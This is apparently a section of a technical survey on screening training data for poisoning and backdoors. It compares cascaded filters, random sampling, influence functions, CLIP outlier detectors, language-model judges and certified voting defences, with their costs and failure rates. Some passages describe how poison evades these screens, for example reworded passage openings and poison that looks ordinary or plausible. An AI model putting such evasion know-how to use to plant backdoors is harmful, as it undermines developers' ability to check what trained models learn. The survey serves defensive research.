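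Suppose the first stage of a cascade takes 0.0001 seconds per item, has a recall of 80% and passes the 5% of items it flags to a second stage. The second stage takes 0.03 seconds per item, about the speed of the gradient screen GradSentry, and never makes a mistake. The cascade averages 0.0016 seconds per item, about 19 times faster than the second stage alone. It leaves 200 of every 1,000 poisoned items in the data, because the second stage never receives them. A developer who measured accuracy only on the items the second stage received would report 100%.

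Letting the first stage flag more items recovers recall. The table assumes that the first stage's scores for clean and poisoned items follow bell curves of equal width, spaced so that flagging 5% of the clean items catches 80% of the poison.

| Share flagged by the first stage | Total recall | Cost compared with the second stage alone | Survivors out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 56% | 75 times cheaper | 436 |
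| 5% | 80% | 19 times cheaper | 200 |
| 20% | 95% | 5 times cheaper | 50 |
| 50% | 99.4% | 2 times cheaper | 6 |

To let through only 100 poisoned items, the number the gibberish backdoor experiments suggest a developer can tolerate, the first stage would have to flag about 11% of all items. The cascade would still be more than 8 times cheaper to run, which is a good trade if the curves are right. But if an attacker designs the poison to look ordinary to the first stage, the curves move together and the saving is no longer worth it.

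Cascades are already used at very large scale for other purposes. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a technical report on a language model, describes a search for factual documents in a web corpus. Running a classifier with 8 billion parameters over the whole corpus would have needed more than 200,000 GPU-hours, so the developers built a cascade that keeps about 95% of the relevant documents for less than a tenth of the compute. Losing 5% of the good documents does little harm. But if a cascade with the same miss rate were screening for poison and an attacker had inserted 10,000 documents, 500 would get through, twice the number that implanted the gibberish backdoor.

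The same report shows that classifiers with similar average test scores can disagree about the most valuable documents, which matters when choosing a first stage. The developers trained one classifier with 0.5 billion parameters and one with 8 billion. Their overall scores were similar, but they ranked documents very differently, especially those that the larger one scored highest. Adding those documents to the training data improved benchmark results more consistently than any other addition, so the small classifier had been rejecting valuable material.

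If clean data are plentiful, a second stage that reviews flagged documents may not be worth having. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) compared two ways of removing text that could teach a model dangerous biology. Both used a blocklist to flag documents with two or more listed terms. One then used a classifier to review the flagged documents, and the other dropped them all. Dropping them all gave the lowest scores on a test of hazardous knowledge, and general-knowledge scores fell by less than one percentage point. The classifier was run only on flagged documents, so it could return some to the corpus but could not find dangerous ones that lacked the listed terms.

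The invented cascade works the same way. Its perfect second stage adds nothing to recall and only restores the 5% of clean items that the first stage flagged. A developer who can do without those items gets the same 80% recall from the first stage alone, using one sixteenth of the cascade's compute. Some of the compute saved could go into a better first stage.

Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026), in *TRIS*, tested a layered filter for retrieval systems, which answer a question by first fetching documents from a store. The study excludes training-set poisoning, but it reports each layer's running time and attack success rate separately, which few papers do. The filter checks only the 50 passages fetched for each question, so its running time does not grow with the size of the store, whereas the running time of a screen for training data grows with the size of the training set.

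The first layer converts the passages into vectors with a second model, sorts them into three clusters and keeps the largest. This takes about 13 milliseconds. The second layer takes 8 milliseconds and discards any passage whose opening nearly repeats the question, a sign that someone wrote it to rank highly for that question. In the third, a language model answers the question from memory and then judges each passage separately, and the filter drops those that clearly contradict the answer. The third layer takes about 2.9 seconds on its own and about 15 seconds when all three layers run.

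With no defence, the attack succeeded on 67% of 100 questions. The two quick layers together cut this to 3% in 12 milliseconds, and the second layer alone cut it to 4%. The second layer's result depended on how the attacker had worded the openings of the poisoned passages. When the researchers reworded the openings, the system still fetched nearly all of the passages, but the second layer removed almost none and the attack success rate rose to 32%. Adding the slow layer cut this to 15% and took an extra 16 to 19 seconds per question.

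The recommended setting runs the slow layer only when the two quick ones disagree, which happened on 21% of questions in a second dataset. That avoids most of the delay but again limits recall, because the slow layer never checks a poisoned passage that passes both quick layers. Most of the attacks that still succeeded on that dataset used passages that imitated a genuine Wikipedia article and changed only the answer. These got past both quick layers, and the slow layer had trouble with them too because the false answer was plausible. The experiments used GPT-3.5-turbo, an old model, and a current one would probably know more of the answers.

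### Checking a random sample

A developer can also run the best available check on a random sample and ignore the rest. If the corpus contains M poisoned items and the developer checks a share q of it, the chance of including at least one is

1 − (1 − q)^M.

If 250 items in a corpus are poisoned, a 1% random sample has a 1 − 0.99^250, or about 92%, chance of including at least one of them. This chance depends only on the share sampled, q, and the number of poisoned items, M, so it is the same for a million documents and a billion.

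The sample can show that the corpus is poisoned, but on average it will contain only two or three of the 250 poisoned items. If the developer removes those and trains on the rest, nearly 250 remain, so the screening has almost no effect. Sampling used as a screen has a recall of q, so the developer would have to check 60% of the corpus to reduce 250 poisoned items to 100.

The 92% also assumes that the checker recognises every poisoned item it reads. If it recognises only half of them, the chance of finding any falls to about 71%. Human readers can do well when they know what to look for. In the Poison Fountain study, three trained annotators marked which of 322 documents were defective, and their agreement score was 0.92, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Six language models, given the same written criteria, agreed with the human labels at scores between 0.16 and 0.57. So a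 developer can't yet assume that a language model can replace human readers, at least for this kind of error; a backdoor document may contain no error at all.

With a fixed number of readers, the chance of reading at least one poisoned document also falls as the corpus grows. A team that reads 10,000 documents has a 92% chance in a corpus of a million, but only about a 0.25% chance in a corpus of a billion.

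Sampling measures common things much better than rare ones. The sample of 322 documents was enough to estimate the defective share of Poison Fountain's output to within about 5 percentage points. A sample of the same size from a corpus in which one document in a million is poisoned would give little more than a rough upper limit on the poisoning rate.

Sampling is a useful way to check the first stage of a cascade. In the earlier example, the first stage passes about 950,000 of a million items without further checks. Sending a random 1% of those to the second stage would add 9,500 checks and increase the compute by about 18%. On average, the sample would contain two of the 200 missed items, and the probability that it contains at least one is about 87%. The developer would then know that the first stage is missing poison, roughly how much, and what it looks like.

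When a screen finds a poisoned item, the developer can also examine everything else from the same site, uploader or time period, which may turn up most of the remaining poison if the attacker used few sources. This follow-up works less well if the attacker spreads items over many unrelated sources. Spreading items out also weakens screens that save time by comparing items only within small batches.

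### Estimating each item's influence

All the checks so far examine what an item looks like. A more direct method is to measure how much the item changed the model. Retraining without each item in turn would measure this exactly, but it is far too slow for a large dataset.

Influence functions, a tool from statistics in the 1970s, estimate the answer without retraining. After training, the model's parameters sit at a point where the total loss is as low as nearby points allow. Giving item i slightly less weight moves that point. To a first approximation, removing the item altogether shifts the parameters by

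IFᵢ = H⁻¹gᵢ.

Here gᵢ is the gradient of the item's loss, or its pull on the parameters. H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the total loss curves in every direction. Where the loss is nearly flat, a small pull moves the parameters a long way, and multiplying by H⁻¹ accounts for that. To estimate how the item affected a particular behaviour, the developer combines the resulting shift in the parameters with the gradient of that behaviour. Estimates for several items add up, so the developer can find the most harmful group by sorting the items by their estimates.

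The method is difficult to apply to large models because the Hessian of a model with d parameters has d² entries. For 7 billion parameters, that is about 5 × 10¹⁹ numbers, or some 200 exabytes. The method also needs a gradient for every training item, each with 7 billion entries that take up 28 gigabytes.

Approximations reduce the computation and storage that the Hessian and the gradients require. Some methods treat each layer of the model separately and describe its curvature with two much smaller tables. Others leave out the Hessian and compare only the directions of gradients. A developer can shrink the gradients by computing them for a low-rank adapter (a small set of extra weights attached to the model) or by projecting them at random onto far fewer dimensions. Pan, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution*, reduced each gradient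 to 8,192 numbers. At 4 bytes a number, each gradient takes about 33 kilobytes, so gradients for a billion items would fit in about 33 terabytes.

Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (*Bergson*, 2026) measured how much accuracy the approximations lose. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model, on Wikipedia text, trained 400 more models on different selections of the data, and compared the real changes in the model's behaviour with the changes four methods predicted. A correlation of 1 would mean a method ranked the effects perfectly.

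| Method | What it does | Rank correlation with the real effect |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Works back through the entire training run | 0.98 |
| SOURCE | Divides the run into a few segments and approximates each | 0.39 |
| EK-FAC | Uses only the finished model and an approximate Hessian | 0.26 |
| TrackStar | Also compresses the gradients | 0.18 |

The drop after the first row is steep. MAGIC needs the intermediate states of the training run, so it does not work on a finished model alone. Quirke and colleagues recommend MAGIC for filtering safety-relevant data when accuracy is crucial, and TrackStar when the training set is very large.

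A correlation of 0.2 or 0.3 may still be enough to find poison. It measures how well a method ranks all effects, most of which are tiny, but a developer only needs the few harmful items to rank near the top. Pan and colleagues added 97 unsafe conversations to about 41,600 harmless ones, and their method found the unsafe ones more accurately than commercial and open moderation classifiers did. They give the unsafe share as under 0.025%, but by their counts it was about 0.23%, which makes the task easier.

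Their method also depended on knowing what to look for. Tracing a model's long harmful answers back to the training data worked poorly, because most of the words are harmless and obscure the signal. The researchers instead used a classifier to pick fewer than 200 suspicious training items, checked them by hand, and searched for others with similar gradients. This is a cascade in reverse, because a few confirmed finds guide the search through the rest of the data. It works for a harm the developer can already recognise, but a developer who doesn't know a backdoor's trigger has no bad output to trace and no examples to start from.

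Screening can also be made faster by distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a slower method. *Influcoder* (Kachler, Sileo and Denis, 2026) computed gradient-based influence for a limited set of examples and trained a small text encoder to reproduce the rankings. On 10,000 conversations, 66 of them toxic, the encoder took 126 seconds, plus 247 to prepare, while LESS, a gradient method that uses low-rank adapters, took 4,801. On the same hardware, a billion items would take about 146 days with the encoder and 15 years with LESS.

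The loss of quality was small. The encoder scored 0.646 and LESS scored 0.659 on area under the precision-recall curve, which is more informative than AUC when the target is rare. Guessing would score under 0.01. The same type of encoder without the special training scored 0.544, so much of the performance came from ordinary similarity of meaning.

Kachler and colleagues report that the encoder's quality drops significantly on data unlike its training examples. This is a serious weakness in a poisoning defence, because an adaptive attacker can choose a kind of poison that the developer left out of those examples. The gradient methods don't rely on such a training set, and the researchers recommend them when the data could be of any kind. A developer could use the encoder for most of the corpus and a gradient method for documents that differ from its training examples, though the study did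 not test this.

An influence estimate can be wrong for reasons other than speed. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) shows that the standard influence function tends to underestimate the effect of removing data when a model has about as many parameters as training items, or more. This happens because H includes the curvature that the item itself contributes. Removing the item takes that curvature away, so the loss is flatter and the parameters move further than the formula predicts. One item makes little difference to H when data is plentiful, but when data is scarce, a single unusual item may supply most of the curvature in its own direction.

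For logistic regression and similar models, the correction is to divide by a number that is easy to compute:

RIFᵢ = IFᵢ / (1 − hᵢ),

where hᵢ, the item's leverage, lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much of the curvature in its own direction the item supplies. Once the developer has H⁻¹ for the standard method, computing hᵢ takes one more multiplication by that matrix, and the added running time in the experiments was negligible.

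The correction can change which item ranks as most influential. In an invented example, a clean item has a standard estimate of 1.0 and a leverage of 0.1, while a poisoned item has an estimate of 0.5 and a leverage of 0.9. The standard method rates the clean item as twice as influential. After rescaling, the clean item scores 1.1 and the poisoned item 5.0.

Rubinstein and Hopkins tested this on a model that tells trucks from cars, trained on 9,600 images with 2,048 features each. They added one mislabelled test image to the training set and used both methods to estimate how much removing it would change the model's output on that same image. The standard estimates were mostly too low, while the rescaled ones were close to the result of retraining. An attacker who knew that a developer relied on the standard method could exploit this gap with high-leverage items, and the rescaled method would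 close it with almost no extra computation.

The experiments cover only logistic regression, and the researchers do not expect the method to be a secure general defence against poisoning. The method still needs H⁻¹, which nobody can compute exactly for a large language model. The researchers did not test whether a similar correction would improve the compressed methods that developers use at that scale.

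## Does a slower detector protect better?

Tests that run fast and slow detectors on the same data do not show that slower detectors are safer, even though surface features, cascades and approximations all save time by ignoring something about an item. In one of the most detailed tests, detectors that needed 15 minutes found poison more reliably than detectors that needed 4 or 11 hours.

### A detector that depends on poison being rare

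In *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) ran that test on CLIP, a widely used method for training on images and their captions. CLIP trains one encoder to turn images into vectors and another to do the same for text. Training moves an image's vector towards that of its own caption and away from those of the other captions in the same batch. A user can then classify a picture by checking which of several captions has the nearest vector.

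CLIP is easy to backdoor. Poisoning 0.01% of its image-caption training pairs can be enough to make it match almost any image containing the trigger with an object the attacker chooses. Huang and colleagues could still download 2.3 million pairs from the web dataset CC3M, so 0.01% of their data is about 230 pairs.

A CLIP model trained on poisoned data places the poisoned images close together, because they share the trigger, and far from everything else. To find them, the researchers draw a random batch of image-text pairs and measure the distance from each image to its 16th nearest neighbour in the batch.

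A poisoned image is usually the only one in a small batch. If a batch of 1,024 pairs contains a poisoned pair, the chance that the other 1,023 are all clean is 0.9999^1023, or about 90%. The image's 16 nearest neighbours are then clean and almost certainly far away. In the full dataset there would be about 229 other poisoned images, so its 16th nearest neighbour would probably be one of them, and the image would look like part of a dense group. The researchers chose batches to save compute, but this also seems to make the poison easier to find.

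Distance alone can mislead, because a clean picture of an unusual subject also lies far from its neighbours. The simplified local outlier factor, or SLOF, corrects for this by comparing an item's distance with the distances of the items around it:

SLOF(q) = (1/k) · Σ d(q) / d(o).

Here d(q) is the distance from item q to its k-th nearest neighbour, and the sum runs over q's k nearest neighbours o. An image scores 1 if all its neighbours have the same d as it does, however sparse the region. A poisoned image with d = 0.9 whose neighbours all have d = 0.5 scores 1.8. A variant called DAO raises each ratio to a power that depends on how many dimensions the data occupy locally.

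In their experiments, the researchers compared each image with a batch of 2,048 images and their captions. The number of comparisons per image therefore stays the same as the dataset grows, so the total grows linearly, whereas in methods that compare every pair it grows quadratically.

### Faster and more accurate

The detection step took 15 minutes on four Nvidia A100 GPUs. Huang and colleagues compared it with two slower methods for labelled data, both of which members of the same team had helped develop. Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL) flags the items with the lowest losses early in training, on the theory that models learn backdoors quickly. Cognitive Distillation (CD) takes 100 optimisation steps per image to search for the smallest part that preserves the model's output.

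The table shows AUC, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, for three of the attacks. The image encoder was ResNet-50, a convolutional network.

| Method | Detection time | Small patch as trigger | Photo filter as trigger | Clean-label patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLOF | 15 minutes | 0.999 | 0.996 | 0.971 |
| Distance to k-th neighbour | 15 minutes | 0.998 | 0.995 | 0.968 |
| LID (local dimensionality) | 15 minutes | 0.993 | 0.611 | 0.882 |
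| SafeCLIP's detector | 15 minutes | 0.834 | 0.464 | 0.469 |
| ABL | 4.1 hours | 0.279 | 0.617 | 0.635 |
| CD | 11.2 hours | 0.972 | 0.983 | 0.487 |

In the full comparison, across ten attacks and two image encoders, SLOF scored higher than ABL in all 20 combinations and higher than CD in 18. Fast detectors did not always do well either, since LID and SafeCLIP's detector took the same quarter of an hour as SLOF and often did far worse.

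Huang and colleagues suggest why the slow methods struggled. In CLIP training, an item's loss depends partly on which other pairs are in its batch, so the loss that ABL tracks is noisy. CD works well when all the poisoned captions follow one template, because this gives the model a strong, uniform signal. In the clean-label attack, where the captions are ordinary and varied, CD did no better than guessing. More computation per image would not fix either problem.

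The researchers then dropped the 10% of pairs with the highest DAO scores and trained a new model on the rest. Before filtering, the nine attacks in this test succeeded on 67% to 100% of triggered images. Afterwards, seven succeeded on fewer than 1%. Accuracy on ordinary images fell only slightly, from 17.0% to 16.2% in the patch experiment, for example. (Both figures are low because 2.3 million pairs is a small training set for CLIP.) Two robust-training methods applied to the unfiltered data did worse against most attacks, and a targeted attack still succeeded every time against both.

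Filtering worked less well on the photo-filter trigger, which still succeeded 9.6% of the time, and on an attack with three triggers and several targets, which succeeded 15% of the time. In the photo-filter test, DAO caught 95% of the roughly 2,300 poisoned pairs while flagging only 0.3% of the clean data. Discarding 10% of the data should therefore have left fewer than about 115 poisoned pairs, which was apparently still enough for a partial backdoor.

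The detector also found a problem in the original CC3M that nobody had planted. The pairs with the highest outlier scores included many placeholders for pictures that were no longer available, and 798 similar pictures of birthday cakes with the same caption. Huang and colleagues used their own CLIP model to reconstruct a pattern that made 92% of test images match the cake caption. Such a pattern succeeded 99% of the time in a public model trained on a larger dataset. Two patterns built the same way for a shark caption succeeded on only 45% and 13%. The comparison somewhat favours the cake, because its search started from a cake picture and the shark searches started from random values. Still, repeated web content seems able to create a backdoor by accident.

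### What the 15 minutes leave out

Detection takes 15 minutes on four GPUs, or one GPU-hour, but it needs a CLIP model that has already trained on the suspect data. That training is not included in the 15 minutes and took about 100 GPU-hours on A100s.

The times for the slow methods also exclude this training, so including it for every method shrinks the gap. If every method ran on all four GPUs, the totals are about 101 GPU-hours for SLOF, 116 for ABL and 145 for CD. SLOF's speed advantage over CD then falls from 45 times to about 1.4 times. Over the whole procedure, SLOF processes about 6 pairs a second per GPU. The gradient screen GradSentry processes about 33 items a second, though on different hardware and a different kind of data.

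A developer who trains a model to filter the data and then trains the final model from scratch roughly doubles the compute for training. A screen whose scoring model stays the same size while the trained model grows adds much less. The developer can limit the extra compute by training a small CLIP model only for detection and then training a larger model on the filtered data, as Huang and colleagues suggest.

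The choice of that detection model matters a great deal. With ViT-B-16, a transformer, as the image encoder, SLOF's AUC on clean-label poison fell to 0.71, and catching 95% of the poison would have meant flagging 79% of the clean data. The attack succeeded only 19% of the time in that setting, so there may have been less to detect. But an attack that blended a faint picture into each image succeeded 96% of the time against the same encoder. On that attack, the plain distance to the k-th neighbour had an AUC of 0.997, compared with 0.88 for SLOF and 0.85 for DAO, which is in theory the most refined of the three measures.

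The other condition is rarity. With k = 16, a poisoned image has poisoned items as its 16 nearest neighbours once the batch contains 17 of them. That corresponds to a poison rate of 1.7% in a batch of 1,024 and 0.8% in a batch of 2,048. Huang and colleagues nevertheless report that the method works at poison rates up to 10%, and their experiment with the patch trigger shows how:

| Poison rate | Average poisoned pairs per batch of 2,048 | AUC, distance to k-th neighbour | AUC, SLOF |
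|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.2 | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| 1% | 20 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 5% | 102 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| 10% | 205 | 0.954 | 0.630 |
| 10%, with k = 256 | 205 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The method keeps working well past the point where poisoned images could hide each other, probably because they remain further apart than clean images are, so their distances still stand out. When 10% of the data is poisoned, SLOF nearly stops working and recovers only when k rises to 256. A batch at that rate holds about 205 poisoned pairs, so a poisoned image's 256th neighbour is clean again.

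A developer who does not know the poison rate could use k = 256 from the start, since results at low rates barely changed between k = 16 and k = 256. But the researchers tested the higher rates with only one trigger. They consider such rates unrealistic for web data, citing an estimate that poisoning 0.01% of a web-scale dataset costs $10 and 0.1% costs $10,000. That argument doesn't apply to a fine-tuning set of 5,000 examples, where 10% is only 500.

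A detector can fail badly when the poison rate changes. LID's AUC was 0.993 at a poison rate of 0.01% but 0.003 at 1%. An AUC near zero means the score separates poisoned from clean pairs almost perfectly but ranks the poisoned pairs as the least suspicious. At the 1% rate, a developer who removed the top-scoring 10% would have discarded clean data and kept nearly all the poison.

Huang and colleagues also tested their methods on CC12M, a dataset of 12 million image-caption pairs. With ResNet-50, SLOF's AUC stayed above 0.99 for eight of nine attacks but dropped from 0.971 to 0.897 for the clean-label attack. On RedCaps, another large web dataset, it was 0.937 for the patch attack and 0.893 for the clean-label attack. Training the detection model on CC12M took 400 GPU-hours for each attack, four times as many as on CC3M, and the compute for detection also rose fourfold, in step with the size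 of the dataset. The poison rates were the same in both datasets, so the larger one contained more poisoned pairs. If an attacker could add only a fixed number of pairs, they would make up a smaller share of a larger dataset, which should help this kind of detector.

Their test of an attacker who knows the defence is less informative. They gave the attacker control of the training process, with an added term that lowered the outlier scores of poisoned images. Detection improved slightly, and SLOF's AUC rose from 0.9986 to 1. This does not show that the method resists an adaptive poisoner who can only place items in a dataset, because that attacker has different options, such as inserting more items.

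### Results from other groups

In *When Modalities Fail to Tango*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested DAO on CC3M against nine attacks at a poison rate of 0.5%. Its average AUC was 0.929, lower than in the original study, and it had to flag 7.9% of clean pairs to catch every poisoned one. Training on the filtered data cut the average attack success rate from 80% to 3.7%. The researchers' own method, which also uses similarities among the captions of suspicious pairs, cut it to 0.1%.

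If flagging 3.3% of the clean pairs catches all the poison, every poisoned pair ranks above at least 96.7% of the clean ones, so the AUC cannot be lower than 0.967. For one attack, the paper reports that false positive rate for DAO but an AUC of 0.845, and its figures for a second attack conflict in the same way. Its comparison with slower methods is also weaker than it looks, because seven of its false positive rates for ABL and SafeCLIP match, to two decimal places, those that Huang and colleagues published for a different recall and different poison rates. The DAO results differ from those of Huang and colleagues, so they probably come from new runs, but the paper adds little independent evidence about ABL.

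*TraceGuard* reports a far worse result. Its comparison of filters for image-text data includes one called Detect-CLIP, which appears to be the local outlier method. Averaged over 19 attacks, that filter caught 7.4% of the poison and flagged 3.8% of the clean items. This may be because the defender in this study filters before training and has only public encoders. An encoder that has never learned the trigger is unlikely to place the poisoned images together, so the signal would be missing. Higher poison rates in some of the test sets could also have contributed. If the encoders are the cause, a developer can't avoid the 100 GPU-hours of training by using someone else's model.

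### Expensive filters that found almost nothing

Language models are among the most expensive filters a developer can run on every item, and they can miss almost all poison. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) studied companies that fine-tune models on examples from users. In their attack, a contributor's examples make the fine-tuned model more likely to reveal other contributors' questions. With 50 poisoned examples, the share of those questions that an attacker could extract almost word for word from one model rose from 2.4% to 8.8%.

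The researchers mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 benign ones and tried four filters. Three were anomaly detectors, set to flag the most unusual 2% of the examples. The fourth was a language model that judged whether each example suited the task, answered the request, and respected safety and privacy. They scored the filters by F1, which combines precision and recall and equals 1 for a perfect filter.

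CVDD, an anomaly detector that learns what typical text in a collection looks like, had the best F1, 0.378, with 39% recall and 37% precision. The language-model judge had an F1 of 0.024, with 4% recall and 1.7% precision. Flagging examples at random would have given about 2% precision. The poisoned examples were competent questions and answers about mathematics, so a judge looking for low-quality or harmful content had no reason to flag them.

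CVDD's recall depended on which text it examined. It was 39% on the responses alone, 14% on the instructions and responses together, and zero on the instructions alone, although the method was the same and the compute similar. Five of the ten combinations of filter and text found no poison. The study does not give running times, so the extra compute used by the language-model judge is unknown, but using a more capable model did not help here.

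The results are similar for image-caption data. The *TraceGuard* comparison included VDC, a filter that uses a multimodal language model to check whether each caption matches its image, and CLIPScore, which only measures the similarity between the image's vector and the caption's. VDC caught 46.9% of the poison and CLIPScore caught 36.5%, but VDC wrongly flagged 23.0% of the clean pairs, five times CLIPScore's 4.6%.

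The averages combine two kinds of attack with different results. When the poisoned captions did not fit their images, CLIPScore was often enough. In a targeted attack, it caught all the poison, while VDC caught 32%. When the attacker kept every image-caption pair plausible, both detectors could fail. Against an attack called MP-Nav, neither caught any of the poison, and VDC wrongly flagged 23% of the clean pairs.

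The researchers explain this with a simple model of what poison has to achieve. They write the increase in the attacker's target behaviour as

ΔJ = R + ε · Σ I(z).

Here ε is the poison rate, I(z) is the combined influence of the poisoned items that share a pattern z, such as a trigger, and R covers interactions and approximation errors. Suppose the attack succeeds only if ΔJ reaches some threshold, and R is too small to reach it alone. Then at least one pattern must have a large I(z), and the lower the poison rate, the larger it must be. This influence depends on how many poisoned items share the pattern and how strongly each one affects the model. Checking that each caption fits its picture limits neither of these, so a detector that judges items one at a time can miss an attack even if it judges each one accurately.

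TraceGuard therefore looks for repeated phrases and for items whose neighbours among the images differ from their neighbours among the texts. It uses small pretrained encoders and does not train on the suspect data. Its high average recall suggests the idea has merit, but the argument is a first-order approximation, and the researchers describe the link between influence and these visible patterns as a prediction to test. A serious weakness is that the method missed the poison at all four of the rates below 5% that they tried. It also removed 5% to 20% of the items from datasets with no poison.

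High recall did not always stop an attack, either. Against the ToxicTextCLIP attack, TraceGuard removed 91% of the poison, but the attack still succeeded as often as before. In a separate control, removing only the detected items left the attack's success rate at 79%, while removing all the poison lowered it to 1.6%.

Some poison may offer no usable signal in individual items. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested filters that caught every poisoned item in a standard backdoor dataset. None caught more than 6% of the poison in the researchers' own dataset, even when the filter was a language model given a full description of the attack. The researchers poisoned the whole dataset in most of these tests, and the attack's success depended on the poisoned share, so the result applies more to a compromised source of fine-tuning data than to a few planted web pages.

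### When a slower detector is worth its cost

A fast detector protects poorly when it doesn't measure whatever distinguishes the poison. A 40-word comment barely changes a page-level quality score, and an encoder that has never learned a trigger can't group the images that contain it. More compute can reveal the difference in such cases. Huang and colleagues used 100 GPU-hours of training to separate the poison, so scoring then took only a quarter of an hour.

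A slower detector adds little if a quick measurement already picks up the signal, and it wastes compute if it looks for something the poison lacks, as the language-model judge did. A developer choosing between detectors should therefore ask which property of the poison each one depends on, and whether an attacker could remove that property without weakening the attack.

A slower detector can also have advantages other than higher recall. *RPP* (2026), a detector for labelled images, takes 0.036 seconds to check each ImageNet picture on an A100, after a one-off training run. At that speed, 2.3 million pictures would take about 23 GPU-hours, compared with one for the local outlier search. Unlike an outlier score, *RPP* provides a certified guarantee under stated assumptions. It also needs a small set of images that the developer trusts to be clean.

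Extra compute is often better used to run a second detector that relies on a different signal than to run a slower version of the first. Suppose a developer discards any item that at least one of two detectors flags. Together they catch at least as much of any given attack as the better detector does alone, and their combined false positive rate is at most the sum of their individual rates. For example, one detector might catch 99% of one kind of poison and 5% of another, while the second does the reverse. If each wrongly flags 5% of the clean data, together they catch at least 99% of each kind and discard at most 10% of the clean data. A slower version of the first detector that caught 99.9% of the first kind instead of 99% would not help against an attacker who chose the second kind.

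A local outlier detector might complement TraceGuard, because it works best when poison is rare and TraceGuard missed poison at rates below 5%. None of these studies tested the combination, and any gain would depend on whether the outlier detector could get features from a model that had learned the trigger.

Averages are a poor guide to choosing a detector. *SCR* (2026) compared a new detector for labelled images with older ones on three datasets. On each dataset, every older detector failed on at least one attack. On one of them, the older detector with the best average recall caught none of the poison from one attack. The new detector caught at least 98% of the poison in every test, but its developers chose which attacks to include.

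Hiding the signal from a detector sometimes weakens the attack. In TraceGuard's tests with attackers who knew the method, changing both the images and the wording in one attack cut recall to 1%, but it also cut the attack's success rate without any defence from 87% to 8%. With another attack, varying the wording lowered recall to 13% and raised the success rate after filtering from 1.6% to 16%. A detector gives lasting protection only to the extent that the attack needs the property it measures. These two results suggest that even a method designed around such properties gives lasting protection against some attacks but not others.

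## What does a provable guarantee cost as the dataset grows?

Any screen can fail against an attacker who learns what it measures. A certificate avoids this problem because its proof covers every possible poisoned item, including kinds nobody has invented yet. Certification lowers accuracy and takes extra compute, and both effects depend on the size of the dataset.

### Splitting the data and voting

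Most certified defences against poisoning build on *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020). A hash function turns each training item into a number that depends only on the item itself. For images, the sum of the pixel values is enough. The remainder when that number is divided by k determines which of k parts of the dataset the item joins. The developer trains one model on each part, and all k models vote on the class of each new input. The class with the most votes wins, and ties go to the lowest-numbered class.

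Inserting an item changes only one part, so it can change only one model and one vote. The same goes for deleting an item. The proof assumes the worst, namely that a single poisoned item gives the attacker full control of the model trained on its part. The attacker's best move is to turn a vote for the winner into a vote for the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. If the winner has n₁ votes and the runner-up has n₂, the prediction cannot change as long as the number of insertions and deletions is at most

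ρ = ⌊(n₁ − n₂ − t) / 2⌋.

The brackets mean rounding down, and t is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 if it would lose.

Suppose 250 models vote on a picture, with 150 votes for "stop sign", 90 for "speed limit" and 10 for other classes. If 30 votes move from "stop sign" to "speed limit", the two classes tie at 120. Ties go to the class with the lower number, so the certificate covers 30 inserted or deleted items if that class is "stop sign" and 29 if it is "speed limit". Altering an existing item counts as a deletion plus an insertion, because the old and new versions may belong to different parts of the dataset, so a certificate of 30 covers only 15 altered items.

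The developer can calculate the certificate from the data at hand, poisoned or not. If the attacker inserted no more than 30 items, the models give this picture the same answer they would have given without them. The guarantee also covers backdoors, because a picture with a trigger gets its own votes and certificate. But the developer does not know whether the attacker inserted more than 30.

The proof also requires training to be repeatable, so that the same part always produces the same model. Levine and Feizi do this by sorting the items and fixing the random seeds, which is easy for small networks but probably much harder for a training run spread over thousands of GPUs.

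### What the votes cost

Hashing takes almost no time, even for a billion items. The main drawback is that each model is trained on only N/k of the N items. With k = 250, each model gets only 200 photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small photographs in ten classes. The table shows Levine and Feizi's results on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits. The median certificate is the number of insertions or deletions at which half the test images are still correctly classified and certified.

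| Dataset | Parts (k) | Items per model | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Median certificate | Total training time on one GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 | 6.6 hours |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 | 13.5 hours |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 | 1.2 hours |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 | 2.4 hours |
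| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none | 5.0 hours |

Digits are easy enough that a model trained on only 20 examples can vote usefully, and the certificate reaches 0.85% of the dataset. Photographs are harder. An ordinary network trained on all of CIFAR-10 gets over 90% right. Splitting the data into even 50 parts lowers accuracy by more than 20 points and gives a median certificate of nine items. Using more parts raises the largest possible certificate, which is half the number of parts, but it also weakens the models, so their votes scatter and the winner's lead shrinks. With 1,000 parts, the vote is right less than half the time, so no median certificate exists.

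In principle, training k models on N/k items each takes no more computation than training one model on all N items. In these experiments, total training time rose with k because each model took a fixed amount of time to start up. This is a minor problem, since the developer can train the models in parallel.

A voting defence needs more compute for prediction because every input has to go through k models. With models of equal size, a 250-part defence runs at 1/250 of the throughput of a single model on the same hardware. A screen uses compute once for each training item, but a voting defence uses extra compute on every prediction.

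### Stronger certificates from the same data

One way to improve the certificate is to use each item several times. In *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) split the data into k × d parts and send each part to d of k × d models. Each model still trains on about 1/k of the data, so its accuracy barely changes. A poisoned item reaches d models instead of one, but there are d times as many votes.

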